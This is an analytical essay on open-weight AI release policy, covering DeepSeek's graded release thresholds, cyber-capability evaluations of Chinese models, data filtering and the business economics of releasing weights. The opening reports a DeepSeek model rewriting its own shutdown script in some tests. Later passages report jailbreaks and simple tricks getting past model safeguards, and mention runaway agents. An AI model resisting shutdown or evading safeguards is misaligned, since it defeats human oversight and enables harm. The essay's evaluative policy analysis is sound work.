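A recent evaluation had shown how much those safeguards can matter. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, to assess DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published its results on 25 November. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), Concordia found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off. The filters thus prevented

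(40 − 12) ÷ 40 = 70%

of these attempts. A model that rewrites a script in a test is a long way from escaping human control, but anyone who runs the downloaded weights without filters of their own gets the version with the higher rate.

DeepSeek would then compare the model with the strongest models that people can download and with leading models that are available only through a service. It would grade the model separately in each of the four areas and ignore its overall ranking, because a model that is average at most things could still be the best in the world at hacking.

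| Grade | The model's ability in one risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open model | It passes the ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least level with the best open model, but below the leading closed ones | DeepSeek carries out a red-line analysis, applies safeguards, considers a staged release and gets its ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At least level with the leading closed models | The red-line analysis also shows a documented safety margin |

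The red lines draw on a framework by Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek would analyze where people will run the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. It would record how severe and likely each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is, how much danger the release adds and how it contributes to the total. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can delay the release, choose a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网科技 reported.

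The policy leaves much to DeepSeek's judgement. It sets no numerical limit for a sufficient safety margin, and DeepSeek does not promise to publish the full analysis. The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but does not have to. But DeepSeek requires the people who test a model to be independent of those who manage its release, and says every model card, the document that accompanies a release, will summarise the tests and explain the decision.

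For L2 models, DeepSeek would rightly prioritise safeguards that still work after release, but the policy also relies on licences and terms of use that cover all four dangers. These terms would apply to downloaded weights only if DeepSeek replaced its usual MIT licence with a stricter one, and criminals and hostile states would ignore them anyway.

### How this compares with American thresholds

The policy has the same basic structure as the American ones. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu signed voluntary commitments. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the commitments aim to encourage companies to identify dangerous capabilities in advance and plan what to do if a model reaches them. DeepSeek's red lines serve this purpose. DeepSeek also treats hosted and downloaded models separately, which follows the reasoning behind OpenAI's release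 of Astra, which relied on safeguards that OpenAI controls.

The main difference is that DeepSeek grades a model against its competitors, while OpenAI's High and Critical levels describe what a model can do. A model that is Critical today will therefore still be Critical next year. If the best open model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 80, a DeepSeek model that scores 65 is L2 and one that scores 82 is L3. If those top scores rise to 70 and 90 six months later, the same two models become L1 and L2, and DeepSeek could then release the weaker one without a red-line analysis.

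This resembles the problem of many small steps that Wallace and colleagues raised in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, and DeepSeek's policy partly solves it. Any model that beats the best open model in one of the four areas is at least L2, so DeepSeek would have to compare it with a fixed red line before releasing it. But another developer without such a rule might release an open model that crosses the line first. DeepSeek could then publish an almost equally dangerous model as L1. It could fairly argue that this adds little risk only if the other developer's model is as easy to misuse.

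OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss was also more demanding than the testing reporters describe in DeepSeek's policy. OpenAI retrained the model as an attacker might. DeepSeek plans to remove the safeguards around its model, but the reports do not mention retraining the model itself. Unless DeepSeek also does the retraining, its tests will tend to underestimate the danger.

American companies have also begun to apply safety conditions to training as well as release. OpenAI has paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic has postponed the start of training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards, as 刘 notes. DeepSeek says it will assess models during training too. If the results are worse than expected, it plans to change the training data or methods, or improve how it detects problems. The accounts of the policy do not describe a threshold at which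 DeepSeek would stop training.

How often the policy would keep weights private is hard to predict. Liang has accepted that DeepSeek trains smaller models than the American leaders, so an L3 grade may be rare unless a model is unusually strong in one area. L2 should be common, because DeepSeek competes with Moonshot and Z.ai to have the best open model. The policy also gives DeepSeek the new option of keeping an L3 model on its own servers for safety reasons, which would prevent other hosts from offering the model more cheaply. Outsiders would then find it hard to tell whether DeepSeek was acting out of caution or self-interest, as they already do with OpenAI.

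### Other Chinese companies

According to Guancha, Alibaba and Tencent recently announced that they would reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, to limit the dangers of releasing weights. Unlike a filter on a server, such a change remains in place when someone downloads the weights, though users might be able to undo it. It could also make the models worse at ordinary work, since a programmer who wants to fix a security flaw needs a model that can find it.

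The founders have said very little in public about dangers specific to open weights. Robin Li and Yang Zhilin did not cite misuse even when they argued against release in 2024. Yan Junjie of MiniMax and Tang Jie of Zhipu have explained what their companies gain from openness, but neither is known for a detailed view on when a model would be too dangerous to publish. This doesn't prove that they are unconcerned. If Chinese companies keep quiet about risk for the reasons that experts gave Digitimes, a founder might discuss it with officials but avoid it in interviews. A founder who publicly called open models dangerous would also give the ministries a reason to end the light treatment they have proposed.

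## Does releasing weights add danger?

Leaders who publish weights and leaders who withhold them disagree first about whether a release adds danger. If it gives criminals nothing new, OpenAI and Anthropic have only commercial reasons to keep their models closed, but if it helps criminals a great deal, a gain in revenue or national standing can hardly make up for the harm. The open models of 2025 added little to what attackers could already do. In August 2026, however, Z.ai released one that nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building attacks. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release four months earlier.

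### What an attacker would use instead

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. Estimating it means asking what an attacker would use if the new model did not exist. Suppose a gang attacks 100 small companies a year, and the number it breaks into depends on which tool it uses (the numbers are invented).

| What the gang uses | Companies it gets into |
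|---|---|
| Search engines and ordinary hacking software | 5 |
| The best open model already available | 10 |
| A closed model whose provider refuses some requests and closes accounts | 11 |
| The new open model | 14 |

Compared with a search engine, which was Zuckerberg's yardstick in 2024, the new model lets the gang into nine more companies. But the gang already had something better than a search engine, so the release really adds

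14 − 11 = 3 companies a year.

If another developer would have published an equally good model four months later anyway, the release is responsible for only four months of the added danger.

Companies can also use the new model to find and fix their own flaws. If that cuts the gang's total from 14 to 10, the release has made the companies slightly safer than before, and its marginal risk is negative. Marginal risk also depends on the attacker. A government with skilled hackers and its own models gains little, while a beginner whom closed services turn away gains the most. Small increases in risk can still add up to a large one, as Wallace and colleagues warned when they tested gpt-oss for OpenAI.

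### Three government tests in ten months

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found DeepSeek's models well behind American ones but much easier to misuse. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but CAISI rated it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. A model that can't do much is not very dangerous even if it complies with malicious requests, so these results gave little reason to fear the releases.

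By July 2026 the Chinese models could do more. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3 and published the results four days before Moonshot published the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In one, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32% for progress towards full attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open model until then. K3 never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The best closed models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

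The other test was an attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Breaking in and taking over the network takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. On average, GLM-5.2 got to step 11, K3 to step 17 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it six and seven times.

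The two institutes found that K3 was significantly less capable than the best closed models, but its release may have added more danger than that gap suggests. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their maximum ability. A criminal who rents a closed model gets the version with safeguards, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. On the other hand, the simulated network had no defenders, did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, and contained a route that its designers had put there on purpose. The institutes took one success in ten to mean that K3 could attack small, badly defended businesses once somebody had given it a way in.

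### GLM-5.3

Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026. In Z.ai's tests, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known flaws, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It came third on V8 flaws, behind those two. Because of the danger, Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks while selected security firms examined the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that this delay was temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to stay registered for as long as they want to use the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

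A month later Anthropic published its own tests. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks without help. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while none of them worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and stands to benefit from this conclusion. However, Fasano and colleagues also note that CAISI had independently rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking, and they grant that defenders can use it too.

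The most informative experiment came from Epoch AI, a research group that sells no AI models. Developers of open-source software often publish the repair for a flaw before it reaches users, which gives attackers time to study the repair and find the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 only what was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model built a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, took less than two days to build, and required the victim only to open a web page.

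This experiment comes close to measuring marginal risk directly. Ament and colleagues say that such attacks used to require a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a frontier model, so few people could carry them out. With GLM-5.3, the main requirement was $1,000. But the experiment makes the attack look somewhat easier than it is, since the team spent more than $100,000 in total preparing and testing its Firefox setup. It spent about the same on Chrome without success. The researchers also reported one of the flaws they had used to Mozilla, which fixed it in the next Firefox update. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

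None of the companies that served GLM-5.3 to the researchers, including Z.ai, blocked the work. The researchers had described it as a security exercise, but a real attacker could make the same claim. A hosted model is safer only if the host checks for misuse. If a third-party host doesn't check, its customers have much the same freedom as people who download the weights, and they don't need their own hardware to run the model.

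### Where are the attacks?

Nathan Lambert, the researcher who writes Interconnects, pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. According to Blanco, Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. In an earlier incident involving a different system, the security company Dream reported in August that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. Open-source agents can run on closed models, so the attack may not have involved open weights.

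By the end of the month Lambert was less sure. So many people had disclosed critical flaws in widely used software that the period became known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) saw this as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He also thought the strain on the people who respond to such emergencies looked like a sign that the system was working. However, disclosing a flaw is different from using it in an attack, and people who disclose one need not say whether an open model, a closed model or a human found it.

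The lack of known attacks is weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a closed one. Anthropic can sometimes tell when customers use Claude to hack, because it can read their requests. In late 2025 it disclosed the first large documented case, a spying campaign in which the attackers had Claude do 80% to 90% of the work, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. Anthropic found and closed the attackers' accounts. If the same group had run an open model on its own machines, investigators might have found the break-ins but not the model used. Counting known cases therefore tends to overstate the danger of closed models relative to open ones.

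The case still weakens the argument for keeping weights closed, because most of the campaign got past Anthropic's safeguards before the company noticed. The attackers could have downloaded a Chinese model and worked unobserved, but they chose Claude, presumably because it was better. While closed models are far ahead, a skilled group may risk getting caught to use one. As open models catch up, that group has less reason to use a model Anthropic can monitor.

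The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, led by Yoshua Bengio, says that open models have large benefits, especially for people with few resources, but warns that their misuse is harder to prevent and trace. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the report also found that the evidence of real harm from AI is strongest in cybersecurity.

### Do defenders gain as much?

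Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to fight off OpenAI's runaway agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concludes from this that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also quotes Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI, who calls the claim overstated. He says hospitals cannot change their tactics in a week the way ransomware gangs can.

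Papadatos has the stronger argument for most organisations. Hugging Face employs some of the world's best machine-learning engineers and already had the means to run a very large model. A hospital with an old scheduling system and two IT staff needs somebody else to find the flaws in its software, and then has to install the fixes, perhaps on equipment it cannot switch off. But other people can do part of that work. Cisco, for example, has released Antares, a set of open models that search code for flaws. A fix to a widely used program also protects everyone who installs it.

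Closed models can help defenders in the same way without helping attackers as much. In Project Glasswing, trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But Anthropic chose the defenders, so a small company or foreign government that was not on the list had to wait. Open weights would have served it better.

Safety researchers' case for open weights is easier to accept, because some of their studies require looking inside a model or altering it, which customers of a closed service cannot do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists work by the institute's own Model Transparency team among these studies. A model can be useful for this research without being the best at hacking, so the benefit supports releasing capable models in general more than releasing the most dangerous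 ones.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that retraining can remove a downloaded model's refusals with little effort. A developer who wants a safeguard to survive release can instead try to keep dangerous material out of the model's training.

In August 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this in a study called *Deep Ignorance*. They built a filter to remove texts related to biological weapons from training data, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required. The filtered models did much worse on the dangerous subjects and as well as the others on everything else the team measured. Most importantly, when the researchers tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps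 of further training, the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after training.

O'Brien and colleagues themselves reported that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody puts it in the prompt or connects the model to a search engine. OpenAI's results fit this. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data, but retraining and web search still brought the model close to o3 in biology. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also less than a hundredth of the size of Kimi K3, and a larger model may be able to work out more of the missing information.

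Filtering also depends on sorting millions of documents correctly. In December 2025, Igor Shilov and colleagues tried a method that tolerates sorting mistakes better. During training, they steered what a model learned about a chosen subject into particular parameters, then deleted those parameters. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many retraining steps as it did after an older method of removing knowledge. This is the same idea as the modular training Amodei has mentioned, but nobody has yet published a frontier model made this way.

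Neither method does much to prevent a model from being used for hacking. Finding security flaws mostly requires understanding code, and a developer cannot filter that out of a model it wants to sell to programmers. Dangerous biology is a fairly separate body of knowledge, and a model can be excellent at programming or translation without it. So the safeguard that best survives release covers biology, the danger for which there is the least public evidence about the newest open models. CAISI did find that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it used for comparison, but this measures which questions the model answers, not how useful its answers would be.

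### What four months are worth

Several groups have measured how far open models trail closed ones. They identify the newest closed model that an open model can match and count the months between the two releases.

| Who measured it | When published | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
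| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task a model can finish | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

*Open-weight models* collects Epoch AI's estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Its figure of four months was still current in September, when Mozilla cited it alongside its own. On Epoch's index of general ability, the gap is 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For hacking, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in most of 2025, so by its measure open models were catching up.

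The estimates could be wrong in either direction. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost half, because open models do worse on private tests that their developers have not seen. A four-month gap would then be nearly eight months. But AISI did not tune the open models for its tests and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

People who favour withholding see the lag as time for defenders to prepare. AISI uses it this way, and the value of the time depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose closed models find a batch of flaws on the first day, and companies then repair half of the remaining ones every two months. After four months a quarter of the flaws are still there, and after seven months

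0.5^(7/2) ≈ 9%.

Three more months would leave an attacker with about a third as many targets. When companies repair flaws this quickly, even a modest delay is well worth having. If they repaired half the flaws every two years, the delay would hardly matter, because nearly nine-tenths would remain after four months.

Most defenders also get less time than the table suggests. Most of Anthropic's customers had no access to a Mythos-class model until Fable 5 came out in June, and GLM-5.3's weights followed less than three months later. Companies outside Project Glasswing therefore had only a short head start, and they couldn't make full use of it because Fable restricted hacking requests.

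The opposite reading is that withholding weights only delays what attackers will get anyway. GLM-5.3 is evidence for this. In July AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made. In September Fasano and colleagues wrote that such open models "have now arrived". The argument is close to decisive for a developer that is merely level with the best open models, because attackers can already get a model as capable as its own. It is weaker for the leading laboratories, because their withholding creates the delay that critics call useless. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, the flaws that Glasswing found would have been open to attackers from the first day.

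The lag between closed and open models may also be shorter than it needs to be because the laboratories that build closed models sell access to them. If Chinese developers have relied on distillation as heavily as OpenAI and Anthropic say, every new closed model on the market helps them build the next open one. The laboratories could lengthen the lag by selling their strongest models to fewer people, but they would lose considerable revenue.

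Amodei has pointed out that vaccinating people takes years. A lag of four or eight months would therefore give almost no protection against a model that could really help someone make a biological weapon. Keeping such a model closed would help only if other developers also kept theirs closed or published versions without the dangerous knowledge.

### Evidence that could change minds

A controlled trial would be hard for either side to dismiss. Researchers could give beginners harmless tasks that require the same skills as an attack, and let some use a search engine, some a closed model with safeguards, and some an open model without them. If the last group did no better than the others, Amodei and Hassabis would have little reason to treat that model's release as dangerous. If it did much better, Zuckerberg could no longer rely on the argument that people can find the same information with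 a search engine. DeepSeek's planned tests with safeguards off would provide part of this comparison if the company published the full results.

Events may settle the question sooner for hacking. The case for open weights would weaken if investigators found an open model on a criminal group's machines, along with evidence that closed services had turned the group away. It would also weaken if break-ins at small organisations rose after each strong release by more than closed models could explain. The case for withholding weights would weaken if break-ins fell while models like GLM-5.3 spread, or if most attackers turned out to get what they want from closed services anyway. Another reason to reconsider withholding would be a large model, trained on filtered data, that still lacked dangerous abilities after people retrained it or gave it a search engine.

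A quiet few years would not be enough to reassure anyone whose main fear is a rare catastrophe. If a release carried a 1% chance of one each year, the chance of five years without any would still be

0.99⁵ ≈ 95%.

The two sides have to rely on experiments when they argue about biological weapons, because by the time real events could settle the question, it would be too late to withdraw the weights.

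## Can a company release its weights and still be paid?

Robin Li told Baidu's staff in 2024 that a company has to keep its models closed to make money. Two years later, Liang Wenfeng told investors that openness does not hurt a company content with a moderate profit. Neither could cite the accounts of a company that earned most of its revenue by selling access to models whose weights it also released. In August 2026 two such companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, published their half-year results after listing in Hong Kong. Revenue at both was several times what it had been a year earlier, but each company lost more than twice what it took in.

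### Two sets of accounts

A developer that gives its weights away can still sell access through its own API, sell apps built on the model, or charge customers for installing and adapting it. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai earned 85% of its revenue by setting up models on customers' own machines. In the first half of 2026, this work brought in 13.5%, and the API and related subscriptions brought in the rest, according to Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

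Installation suits an open-weight developer because a bank or ministry that can download the model for free may still pay someone to make it work with its own data. It was also more profitable for Z.ai than the API. Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) reported that the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell from 50% to 26% as more of its sales came from the API. But Z.ai's installation revenue fell by a fifth, partly because the company became choosier about such work, while its API revenue rose more than 27-fold.

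MiniMax depends more on its own apps. They brought in 37% of its revenue, and the API and other business services brought in 63%, according to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The apps include the video generator Hailuo AI. Shortly after the half-year ended, MiniMax released the weights of H3, a video model that rivals could use to build a competing app.

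The table puts the two companies side by side, with Z.ai's figures converted at the rate in its own filing.

| First half of 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Direct cost of sales | $105 million | $96 million |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
| Loss, leaving out share awards and other special items | $292 million | $293 million |
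| Revenue as a multiple of direct cost | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Multiple needed to pay for research too | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The last row uses the break-even condition from Liang's pricing argument, in which a laboratory has to charge 1 + T/S times its serving cost S to pay for training and research T. Both companies would have had to charge about four times their direct costs, not counting offices and advertising. Charging Liang's "six times" would have been enough, but neither company charged close to that.

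Growth could close the gap instead, because the research bill doesn't rise with every new customer. Z.ai's managers said that revenue in August, multiplied by twelve, came to $1.6 billion. Six months at that pace would bring in $800 million, and at the API's gross margin of 24.6% Z.ai would keep

0.246 × $800 million ≈ $197 million,

which is 62% of what it spent on research in the first half. It would need a margin of about 40% to cover all of it. MiniMax has further to go. Its founder, Yan Junjie, gave an annualised figure of more than $800 million for August, according to Yicai's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026). At that pace and its current margin of 18%, the company would cover about a quarter of its research. Yan wants the next model, M3.1, to cost about a third as much to run as M3 did at launch. If that applied to all of MiniMax's costs and prices stayed the same, its margin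 would rise to about 73%, nearly enough. But he plans to lower prices to attract more users.

Closed laboratories such as OpenAI have also lost a great deal of money while growing, so these losses don't prove that openness is expensive. Gross margin is a fairer test, because competition from hosts would reduce it. Z.ai's margin on its API rose by 25 percentage points in a year when anybody could download its models, and its average API price doubled between January and August. So releasing its weights did not stop Z.ai from charging more, at least while chips were scarce. Caixin Global (2026) reported in June that Z.ai and MiniMax had both raised their API prices because demand was strong and computing capacity was limited.

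### Investors pay the difference

For now, investors pay for most of the research. In July Z.ai sold new shares for about HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion), according to the journalist Li (2026) in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*. That is 28 times the company's revenue in the preceding half-year, and would pay for more than six years of research at the current rate of spending.

Openness probably helped Z.ai raise this money by making the company known. If so, it was worth far more to Z.ai than any API sales it lost to hosts. Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects that Chinese laboratories first released their weights for practical reasons. They needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area, where developers had little reason to pay an unfamiliar Chinese company for a closed model. MiniMax now earns 61% of its revenue outside mainland China.

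But a share price is a poor basis for a business model. Z.ai's shares rose from HK$116 at the listing in January to HK$2,980 in June, then fell to HK$1,195 at the end of August, while its weights stayed just as open. A company that relies on openness to impress investors has to keep impressing them, and they may eventually ask why it gives away models they funded.

Z.ai told shareholders that "open-source and safety are not cost items", because wide distribution gets a model feedback from real tasks. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a customer who runs GLM on private machines sends nothing back to Z.ai unless they choose to. Z.ai learns most from people who use its own service, and it has shown that it can find them without releasing anything. Before launching GLM-5.3-Flash, it offered the model anonymously, as Ox-Alpha, on OpenRouter and the coding service OpenCode. Within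 a week Ox-Alpha was the most used model on both, and it processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. Users did not know who had made it, so Z.ai's reputation for openness could not have drawn them. Companies often offer such test models free, which would explain some of the demand.

MiniMax told its shareholders much less about openness. Its announcement says only, in part of one sentence, that H3's open weights widen the options for business use and "developer innovation".

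### When the machines run out

Moonshot has the best practical reason to let other companies run its models. It had been short of computing power for months before it stopped taking new Kimi subscribers in July 2026. Soon after releasing K2.5 early that year, it had to tighten API limits, and some business customers offered commitments worth tens of millions of dollars, with money upfront, to get priority. By early March its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026).

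A company without enough computing power to serve every customer loses little when another host serves one it would have had to turn away. That customer may also get used to Kimi and come back later, or build a product that needs it. Kyle Chan told Krywko that Moonshot could go on selling subscriptions and API access after others began hosting K3. He also said that American export controls, which have limited Chinese laboratories' supply of advanced chips since 2022, had left them short of computing power, which made releasing weights more attractive. Krywko adds that the controls don't fully explain why they release weights.

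The July shortage is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it. Moonshot promised K3's weights before the rush of subscribers, so the shortage can't have caused the decision, though the company already knew from K2.5 that a popular release strained its servers. It could also have rationed access by raising its price, as Z.ai did. And the benefit lasts only as long as the shortage, because once Moonshot has enough machines for everyone who wants Kimi, it could itself serve the customers who go to other hosts.

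### Charging the hosts

Moonshot now uses its licence to negotiate payment from large hosts, where a year earlier it required only credit. When it released K2 in July 2025, it added one condition to the permissive MIT licence. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in *monthly* revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2". Willison (2026) notes that Moonshot no longer calls the K3 licence a modified MIT licence. Hosts now need a separate agreement if they and their affiliated companies have more than $20 million in total revenue over any twelve months, which is a twelfth of the earlier revenue threshold.

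The technology blog Interconnected calls the new threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot has asked for as much as 30% of revenue in some of these agreements, according to a Reuters report cited in the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT. The Chinese IT company Chinasoft International has disclosed a revenue-sharing deal.

Such a fee changes the contest between developer and host. A host that pays 30% of its revenue keeps 70%, so to break even it has to charge at least

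1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43

times its own costs. Moonshot can then charge up to 43% more than the host's costs without being undercut, and it also earns something when the host wins the customer. Suppose people want 100 units of Kimi at $15 each and, if Moonshot releases the weights, hosts end up serving 60 of them. Moonshot's revenue would be as follows.

| Moonshot's choice | It has machines for 40 units | It has machines for all 100 |
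|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights closed | $600 | $1,500 |
| Release them without a fee | $600 | $600 |
| Release them and take 30% from hosts | $870 | $870 |

During a shortage, releasing the weights and charging a fee is the best choice. When there are enough machines, keeping the weights closed looks better, unless release attracts enough new customers to increase total demand. In this example, Moonshot would need hosts to serve 200 units instead of 60 to match the closed company's $1,500, though it would not pay for the machines. The companies' accounts do not yet show whether openness can enlarge the market that much.

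MiniMax set stricter terms for M2.7, an earlier model than M3. The license, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB as *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*, allows free non-commercial use and requires written permission for any commercial use. According to the technology site BestHub, MiniMax later clarified that people could use the model for free for their own coding on their own machines and for academic or non-profit research. With M3 it returned to a revenue threshold, so the industry has not moved steadily towards stricter terms.

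BestHub attributes the stricter licences to the large Chinese cloud companies. ByteDance's Volcano Engine, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud had begun to sell programmers monthly plans that ran on other companies' open models, at prices far below what the models' developers charged through their own APIs. The cloud companies could accept low margins because they had other reasons to win the customers, whereas Liang expected third parties to stay away because their costs were too high to make a profit at DeepSeek's price. Independent hosts have also done well out of open models, and it is understandable that a developer that paid for all the training would want a share. Investors raised their valuation of one such host, Fireworks AI, from $4 billion to $17.5 billion in seven months, according to the venture capital firm Wing's *Kimi*.

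In one example of a negotiated arrangement, Databricks, an American data company, sells Kimi models as part of its own service and forbids customers to use the models or their output to build or distil a competing model. Moonshot gets much the same promise from Databricks' customers that OpenAI and Anthropic demand from theirs. People with enough hardware at home can still use K3 as an open-weight model, but for a cloud company it has become closer to a product distributed on commission.

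### Alibaba's largest models

Alibaba had more reason than a start-up to keep its best model on its own servers, because it owns the cloud where customers would use it. Ben Thompson writes in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that in early 2026 the company stopped releasing the weights of its leading models. Lambert describes the practice as older, saying that Alibaba's largest models were generally available only through its API. The closed Qwen3-Max of September 2025 supports his account. Qwen 3.7 Max was still closed in July 2026.

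On 19 July, however, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 Max and promised to release its weights soon. Thompson suspects that Xi Jinping's speech in favour of openness two days earlier prompted the change. But Moonshot had unveiled K3 on the day of the speech and promised to release its weights later that month, which would have made a closed Qwen harder to sell. We can't tell from the timing how much the speech and the competition each influenced Alibaba.

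Alibaba's shares rose by as much as 5.4% on the next trading day. Investors were reacting to a model that the company ranked second only to Anthropic's Fable 5, so the rise doesn't mean they liked the promise to release its weights, though the promise didn't frighten them. Alibaba could also replace some of the lost API sales with cloud rentals, since few companies own machines that can run a model of this size.

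### Dean Ball's warning

Even if Moonshot and Alibaba can profit from releasing their weights, they might do so at the expense of the companies that spend the most on new models. This concern led OpenAI's Dean Ball to warn of "full AI communism" in July 2026.

Ball's argument starts from the claim that open weights slow AI down. Lambert accepts this claim and explains that good open models limit what closed laboratories can charge, which leaves them less profit to put into the next model. Investors also become less willing to fund these laboratories because they expect them to be worth less in the long run. Ball wrote that AI might become a public good "rather than a market product" in a world dominated by open weights (quoted in Bedor, 2026, *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad*). If no private company can expect to recover the cost of training, presumably only a government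 will pay for it, and would then decide what to build.

Lambert agrees with Ball about the direction of the effect but disagrees that it is bad. He doubts it is strong enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from becoming two of the world's most valuable companies. He argues that somewhat slower progress at the frontier would give people more time to deal with dangerous new abilities, that cheaper models would spread faster through the rest of the economy, and that a handful of laboratories would make fewer of the decisions. He thinks Ball caused much of the anger by using the word "communism" without explaining it.

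Thompson disputes that free weights threaten profits. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but a model uses machines and electricity for every answer, even if its weights were free. He therefore compares AI to a commodity such as oil. If three suppliers can each make ten units, at a cost of $10, $15 and $20 a unit, and buyers want 25 units at $20, the price settles near $20 because buyers need some of the most expensive supplier's output. The cheapest supplier makes a profit of about $10 a unit, the next makes about $5, and the last makes almost nothing. The cheapest supplier can therefore still profit when weights are free, and Thompson thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are probably among the cheapest for work of a given quality. K3's output tokens cost half as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but it needs more of them. Wing puts K3 at $0.94 per task on one set of tests, against $0.55 for GPT-5.6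 Terra, another closed OpenAI model.

Thompson's example can also be used against his argument, because it illustrates Ball's problem. The middle supplier earns $50 on its ten units. If it is a laboratory that spent $60 on research, it loses money, while a host with the same costs and no research keeps the whole $50. Thompson answers that the market for using models will grow much faster than the cost of training them, so laboratories can earn low margins on enormous volumes. Z.ai's figures for August suggest he may be right, but they come from a period when demand exceeded supply.

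Bedor questions whether closed laboratories are the only private companies willing to pay. Companies have long shared the cost of basic software that none of them could profitably sell, and competed on what they built on top of it. He expects chip makers, start-ups and large users of AI to have similar reasons to fund open models, and thinks Google and Meta might fund them to stop OpenAI from building an advertising business. This argument answers the fear of state control well, but it is weaker on the pace of progress. Thousands of programmers can improve Linux a little at a time, whereas somebody has to pay for a whole training run at once. Nvidia or Meta might pay for a good open model without paying for the most advanced one possible.

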